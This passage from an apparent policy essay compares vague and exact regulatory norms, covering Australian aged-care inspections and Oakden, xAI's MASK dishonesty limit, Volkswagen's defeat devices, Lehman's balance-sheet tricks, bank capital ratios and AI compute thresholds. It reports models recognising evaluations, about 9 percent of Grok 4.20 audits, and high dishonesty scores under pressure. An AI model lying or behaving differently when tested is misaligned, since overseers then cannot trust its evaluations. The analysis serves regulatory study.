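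After a change of government in 1996, Australia replaced these inspections with accreditation. A new agency, funded largely by fees from the homes, assessed them against 44 "expected outcomes", usually every three years, with shorter visits in between. Assessors spent more of their time on documents and management systems and somewhat less on interviews with residents.

Carnell and Paterson (2017), in *Review of National Aged Care Quality Regulatory Processes*, report how many homes met all 44 outcomes:

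- 64 percent in 2000
- 92 percent in 2006
- 97.8 percent in 2015

Some of this improvement may be real. Perhaps 200 homes closed instead of applying for accreditation, and Braithwaite and colleagues credit the new system with getting homes to measure problems such as pain and show that these were being reduced. But the agency's methods inflated the figures. In 2004–05 it counted homes that had failed an outcome as compliant if they later corrected the problem. Assessors generally didn't record problems that homes corrected during the visit.

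The agency had set itself a compliance target of 94 percent, which gave it a reason to avoid finding failures. During one inspection the researchers observed, all three assessors were worried about the poor standard of care but reported nothing negative to the home. Other assessors complained that supervisors had overturned their findings without explanation. Agreement between inspectors would be almost meaningless under these conditions, because two people who each passed a random 97.8 percent of homes would agree about 96 percent of the time.

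A determined assessor could still find a failure. In 2005, an assessor working alone noticed an old dressing curling at the edges, and the resident told her that no nurse had checked the wound since putting it on. She compared three residents' records with the home's own policy and found that staff were not monitoring wounds properly. The acting director of nursing told her to "eat it". The assessor recorded the failure anyway, though she thought her superiors might side with the home.

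### Oakden

Oakden, a state-run home in South Australia, cared for older people with severe dementia or complex mental illness. In February 2016, assessors found that it met all 44 outcomes, and the agency accredited it for three more years. Early that year, staff gave a resident named Bob Spriggs ten times his prescribed dose of a medicine, and he went to hospital with unexplained bruises. His family's complaints led to an investigation by the state's chief psychiatrist, and the government closed the home in June 2017.

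The investigation found that staff had restrained residents unlawfully, probably for convenience or as punishment. They had also left distressed residents lying on the floor, a practice recorded as "floor time". One of the 44 outcomes was that residents "receive appropriate clinical care". Although "appropriate" is vague, no defensible reading of it allows staff to leave distressed residents on the floor.

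The inspection history in Carnell and Paterson suggests that the result depended heavily on how assessors carried out their visits.

| Date | Visit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Nine days, after a warning from the federal health department | 18 of 44 outcomes met |
| March 2008 | Five days, after a resident's death | 30 of 44 met |
| August 2008 | Three days | All 44 met |
| February 2016 | Two days, announced in advance | All 44 met |
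| November 2016 | One assessor, unannounced | All the outcomes checked were met |
| March 2017 | Three assessors over nearly a fortnight, after press coverage | Severe failures, followed by sanctions |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the short visits, because assessors made the long ones when they already suspected serious trouble, and Oakden may have improved for a while in 2008. But the chief psychiatrist's team examined clinical records going back to 2005 and found no appreciable difference in outcomes over the whole period. Oakden had become "better at knowing how to produce documents and records" that assessors wanted to see.

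Defenders of the system argued that Oakden was a rare case because it came under both state health regulation and federal aged-care regulation. Carnell and Paterson accept that it was unusual but conclude that most of its failures could have happened in any home.

### Whether the wording, the inspections or the penalties changed

Australia did change the wording in 1997, replacing 31 standards with 44 outcomes, many of which described management processes that a home could document without improving anyone's care. Carnell and Paterson also report complaints that vague descriptions made assessments inconsistent, and they recommend clearer measures, especially for clinical care. This is a fair objection to relying on broad wording. But the new wording can't be the whole explanation, because officials had begun to read the standards more leniently before the change, and the outcome on pain used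 identical words under both systems.

Penalties changed less than one might expect. Braithwaite and colleagues describe enforcement as weak even in the programme's best years. It weakened further in the first three years of accreditation, when the government withdrew funding from only one of about 3,000 homes, but by the mid-2000s it had returned to roughly its earlier level. Oakden faced sanctions in 2007, and within nine months it had gone from meeting 18 of the 44 outcomes to meeting all of them, at least on paper. The government could have imposed sanctions again in 2016, but its assessors had reported no failures that would justify them.

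That leaves the inspections as the most likely main cause. Assessors relied more on what homes chose to show them, homes knew the dates of the main audits, and supervisors had a pass rate to protect. The agency still made 4,251 visits to 2,678 homes in 2015–16. Most were unannounced, but nearly all of the unannounced visits looked only at selected aspects of care. Only 13 were full audits prompted by suspected failures. No study isolates the effect of the inspections from other changes, such as the growing frailty of residents, so this is a judgement based on the history.

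The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, examined the whole system from 2018 to 2021. It blamed substandard care on both poor providers and "fundamental systemic flaws" in how Australia designed and governed aged care, as quoted in COTA's *Final Report of Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety*. It also criticised the law for focusing on providers' funding instead of older people's needs. These findings are too broad to show how much the wording of the standards mattered. The commission made 148 recommendations, and a new Aged Care Act took effect in November 2025, according to the Queensland Public Advocate's *Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety*.

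A regulator that leaves judgement to inspectors can check whether that judgement is still sound by occasionally sending a second team that doesn't know the first team's verdict. This is roughly how the Americans found that their state and federal inspectors rarely agreed. An AI regulator could do the same with a few models a year and publish how often the two teams disagreed about whether the safeguards were "appropriate". The second team would need more time and better access than the first, because a second team making another two-day announced visit to Oakden would probably have passed it too.

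## Exact limits and how they are evaded

If a norm sets an exact limit of 50, inspectors can't disagree about whether a reading of 71.9 exceeds it, as they could about whether a safeguard is "appropriate". But a company can still ignore the limit, change the test or make its product behave differently during measurement.

### xAI's limit on lying

In a framework dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made the release of any model conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK." This improved on the draft of February 2025, which xAI (2025) expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not restrict any model the company was then building.

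MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying. For example, the model might have to answer a journalist as the publicist of a company whose product has injured people.
2. The tester asks about the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes.
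3. The tester compares the two answers.

An answer counts as a lie only if it explicitly contradicts a consistent belief of the model. A model with less consistent beliefs can therefore get a better score. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and lie in 60 percent of the cases where they have a consistent belief. The first has consistent beliefs on 900 questions, so it lies on 540 and fails with 54 percent. The second has them on only 750, so it lies on 450 and passes with 45 percent.

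Six days after the date on the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for the coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The card does not mention the limit. xAI writes that the score did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But in the same card, xAI says it ran most of the usual tests because people can use the model as a general-purpose chat model.

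The framework had no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit did not depend on a model's capabilities or use. The limit ruled out this release on any defensible reading, but xAI went ahead. xAI could have written "general-purpose assistants" into the framework a week earlier, when readers could still have objected that a model that runs commands on someone's computer also needs to be honest.

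The next models came in below the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, lists a rate of 47 percent for Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, scored 49 percent when it reasoned before answering and 46 percent when it did not, compared with 43 percent for the older Grok 4. (Gallagher calls the 49 percent an honesty rate, but xAI lists it as dishonesty.)

If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, the margin of error for a rate near one half is

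1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03,

or about three percentage points, so a score of 49 percent is hardly distinguishable from a failure. The card doesn't show that xAI aimed for a narrow pass. But a developer that wanted one could run the test several times and publish the best result, because the framework did not specify how many runs to make or which one counts.

### How the limit disappeared

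In December 2025, xAI (2025) rewrote the framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and kept the limit. From 1 January 2026, California could have fined xAI for releasing a model that did not meet the limit.

xAI then changed the test it used. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27 percent on "a modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. The figure covers only the single-agent mode. xAI reported no result for the multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfere with those given to each copy. The technical problem is plausible, but it meant xAI released a mode with no score to compare with the limit.

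xAI dropped both MASK and the number in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). The company now proceeds with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", which is almost exactly the wording of the EU's Code of Practice. The framework refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them.

About a week later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The company tracks this score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a rate of 1.90 percent for the next model.

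| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test | Published limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% and 46% | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, one mode only | Modified MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None |

There is a good argument for the new scoring, since an actor who plays a liar is not lying. The models may also have become much more honest. But readers can't separate the effect of the new scoring from a real gain in honesty, because the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 do not give scores on the original test. Running Grok 4.1 on the new test would have settled most of the question.

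Keeping the limit would not have guaranteed much safety either. According to the LessWrong post, it is nearly meaningless because passing provides little evidence that a model is safe. In Diver's terms, the limit was transparent but not very congruent. Its main value was that outsiders could see when xAI had crossed it, which they no longer can. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for biology and chemistry, but the framework contains no number to check this against.

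### Volkswagen's cars and the published test

Volkswagen evaded an exact emissions limit by building diesel cars that could recognise the test. American rules allowed the cars to emit at most 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Laboratories checked this by running a car on rollers through a fixed, published schedule of speeds.

During an emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a known pattern, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect a test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

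Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring on the road. For a 2014 study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars:

- a Volkswagen Jetta, which emitted 15 to 35 times the limit
- a Volkswagen Passat, which emitted 5 to 20 times the limit
- a BMW X5, which generally stayed at or below it

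Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The BMW showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary driving. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but Californian officials still measured high emissions afterwards. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software, and the scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

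American law already banned such software, known as a "defeat device", so the norm as a whole did rule out these cars. The cars were approved because regulators accepted a laboratory result as proof of how a car behaved elsewhere, and Volkswagen's engineers knew from the published procedure exactly what the laboratory would do.

A less predictable test helped where a vaguer limit would not have. From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a test in real traffic as well as the laboratory test. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 milligrams. A car that emitted 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory but 500 in traffic would pass the laboratory test and fail the road test, even though the road limit was higher.

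AI developers face the same problem even when nobody cheats. xAI's framework of August 2025 warned that a system that recognises a test may change its behaviour "intentionally or unintentionally". In about 9 percent of cases in xAI's automated audits of Grok 4.20, the model's output stated that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledges that the model may sometimes have recognised a test without writing so. A fixed public test such as MASK is especially easy to recognise because its questions may be in the training data. A regulator could keep the questions secret and change them for each model.

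### Creative compliance

Unlike Volkswagen, which broke the law, some companies defeat a law's purpose while staying within its wording. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, calls this creative compliance. She and Christopher Whelan described it in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), using company accounts as a main example. Exact rules make it easier because they show where the boundary is, so a lawyer can design a transaction that falls just outside the rule's scope.

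The investment bank Lehman Brothers evaded an exact limit before it collapsed in 2008. Banks often borrow for a few days by selling securities and agreeing to buy them back. Accounting rules normally treated this as a loan, so the securities stayed on the bank's balance sheet. That treatment depended partly on whether the cash received nearly matched the value of the securities, and accountants worked with a range of about 98 to 102 percent.

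Lehman handed over securities worth $105 for every $100 in cash. It argued that this put the deal outside the range, recorded it as a sale, and used the cash to pay off other debts just before the end of the quarter. A few days later it borrowed again to buy the securities back. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate, reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of the second quarter of 2008. This lowered its published ratio of net assets to capital from 13.9 to 12.1.

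Nobody would have paid the extra cost of such a deal for its own sake. Valukas did not need to decide whether the deals satisfied the accounting rule, because the more serious problem was that Lehman had hidden the practice from investors.

One remedy is to add a broad standard to the exact rule, such as a duty not to arrange transactions mainly to avoid the rule. The American ban on defeat devices supplements the 0.07 limit in this way. The limit is enough for ordinary cases, and the ban covers designs that meet it only during the test. Any broad standard needs an outside judge to decide whether someone has broken it.

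### Simple is not the same as vague

Another remedy is to close each loophole with a new rule, but this can make a norm so complicated that few people can apply it, as American nursing-home inspectors found with their list of more than a thousand rules. A norm can be simple without being vague, like Kaplow's speed limit of 70 mph, so simplifying such a list does not require the vaguer wording that its critics sometimes recommend.

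A norm is simple if people need few facts and few steps to apply it. It is vague if informed people can apply it to the same facts in good faith and reach different conclusions. Bank regulation has both simple and complex norms, and some of each are vague while others are exact.

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Capital must be at least 3 percent of assets" | "Banks must hold adequate capital" |
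| Elaborate | A fixed percentage for each of hundreds of kinds of asset | Twenty factors for an official to consider, with no weights |

Capital here means roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The international Basel II rules mostly used the elaborate approach. Banks had to multiply each asset by a risk weight and hold capital of at least 8 percent of the weighted total. Large banks could estimate many of the inputs with their own models if a regulator approved.

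These two invented banks show how the measures can disagree.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated mortgage securities, weight 20% | $80 billion | None |
| Company loans, weight 100% | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Capital | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Weighted assets | 0.2 × 80 + 20 = $36 billion | $100 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 3 / 36 = 8.3% | 6% |
| Plain ratio of capital to assets | 3% | 6% |

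Bank A passes the 8 percent test and Bank B fails it. But if the mortgage securities lose 4 percent of their value, Bank A loses $3.2 billion and is insolvent. In 2007 and 2008, many top-rated securities lost far more than 4 percent.

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England tested the two measures in a 2012 speech, *The dog and the frisbee*. They took about 100 of the world's largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, and compared those that later failed with those that survived. The plain ratio differed significantly between the two groups (chance would produce so large a difference less than 1 percent of the time), but the risk-weighted ratio did not. A 2014 Bank of England study of 116 large banks, by David Aikman and colleagues, also found that the plain ratio did better.

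Their explanation is that the weights in an elaborate formula must be estimated from past data, and severe banking crises are rare. Weights that closely fit a calm period can be badly wrong in the next crisis. The argument is weaker where there is plenty of data, so risk weights may work well for thousands of small, similar banks.

There are several objections to drawing a general lesson from this result:

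- It comes from one crisis, and the researchers had to count some government rescues and forced mergers as failures.
- American and European accounting rules measure large banks' assets differently, which distorts a plain ratio across countries.
- A bank under a plain ratio needs the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so it has a reason to choose the risky loan.
- Before 2008, regulators in many countries enforced the risk-weighted ratio but not the plain one. Banks therefore had more reason to manipulate the risk-weighted ratio, which would have made it a worse predictor.

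The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to turn a good predictor into a rule, and later experience supports it. Basel III added a plain minimum of 3 percent but kept the risk weights. In 2018, the Basel Committee warned that some banks were shrinking their balance sheets around reporting dates, much as Lehman had. Regulators can counter this by averaging over the whole quarter, which makes the rule slightly longer but keeps it exact.

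Using both the plain and the risk-weighted capital ratio is sensible because they fail in different ways. The plain ratio limits how many low-weight assets a bank can hold, and the weighted ratio limits how many risky ones it can hold.

### Computing triggers in AI law

AI laws rely on a similarly plain number to decide which models they cover: 10²⁵ training operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. For most language models, a developer can estimate the figure before training begins:

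operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's learned numbers. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the European trigger and below the Californian one.

An official with access to a data centre's records can check the estimate without judging how dangerous the model is. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10,000 of them need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. A developer could hardly hide a run of that size from the company renting it the chips.

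The threshold becomes outdated in two ways. First, ordinary models grow past it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, up from only a handful two years earlier. Second, developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations could be matched 32 months later using about 6 × 10²³, one-sixteenth as many.

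A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. That is about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, yet the model competed with others trained well above it. Developers can also improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute.

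Lawmakers and researchers have responded in several ways since 2025.

| Change | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a revenue test of $500 million to the computing trigger | Adopted in California in 2025 and in New York's final RAISE Act | Misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing yet |
| Cover cheaper models trained on a frontier model's answers | In the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 | Hard to prove where the training data came from |
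| Count a company that modifies a model as its developer if it uses more than a third of the original computing | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Small modifications can also add dangerous abilities |
| Regulate companies by their spending on AI research instead of regulating models | Proposed by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in 2025 | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |

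The EU also lets the Commission designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and lets the developer of a model above it argue that the model is exceptionally safe. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case. This handles a model like DeepSeek-V3 better than a fixed limit would, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

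Regulating companies by their spending would stay relevant longest, because a frontier laboratory has to spend heavily whichever technique it uses. It would also be hard to evade by splitting one training run into several. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a threshold of about $1 billion a year as an illustration. Inflation and cheaper chips would eventually date that figure too, though more slowly than a count of operations.

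By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions, including the one that sets the 10²⁶ threshold. The department can't change the threshold itself, so an outdated one will stay in force until the legislature votes to replace it.
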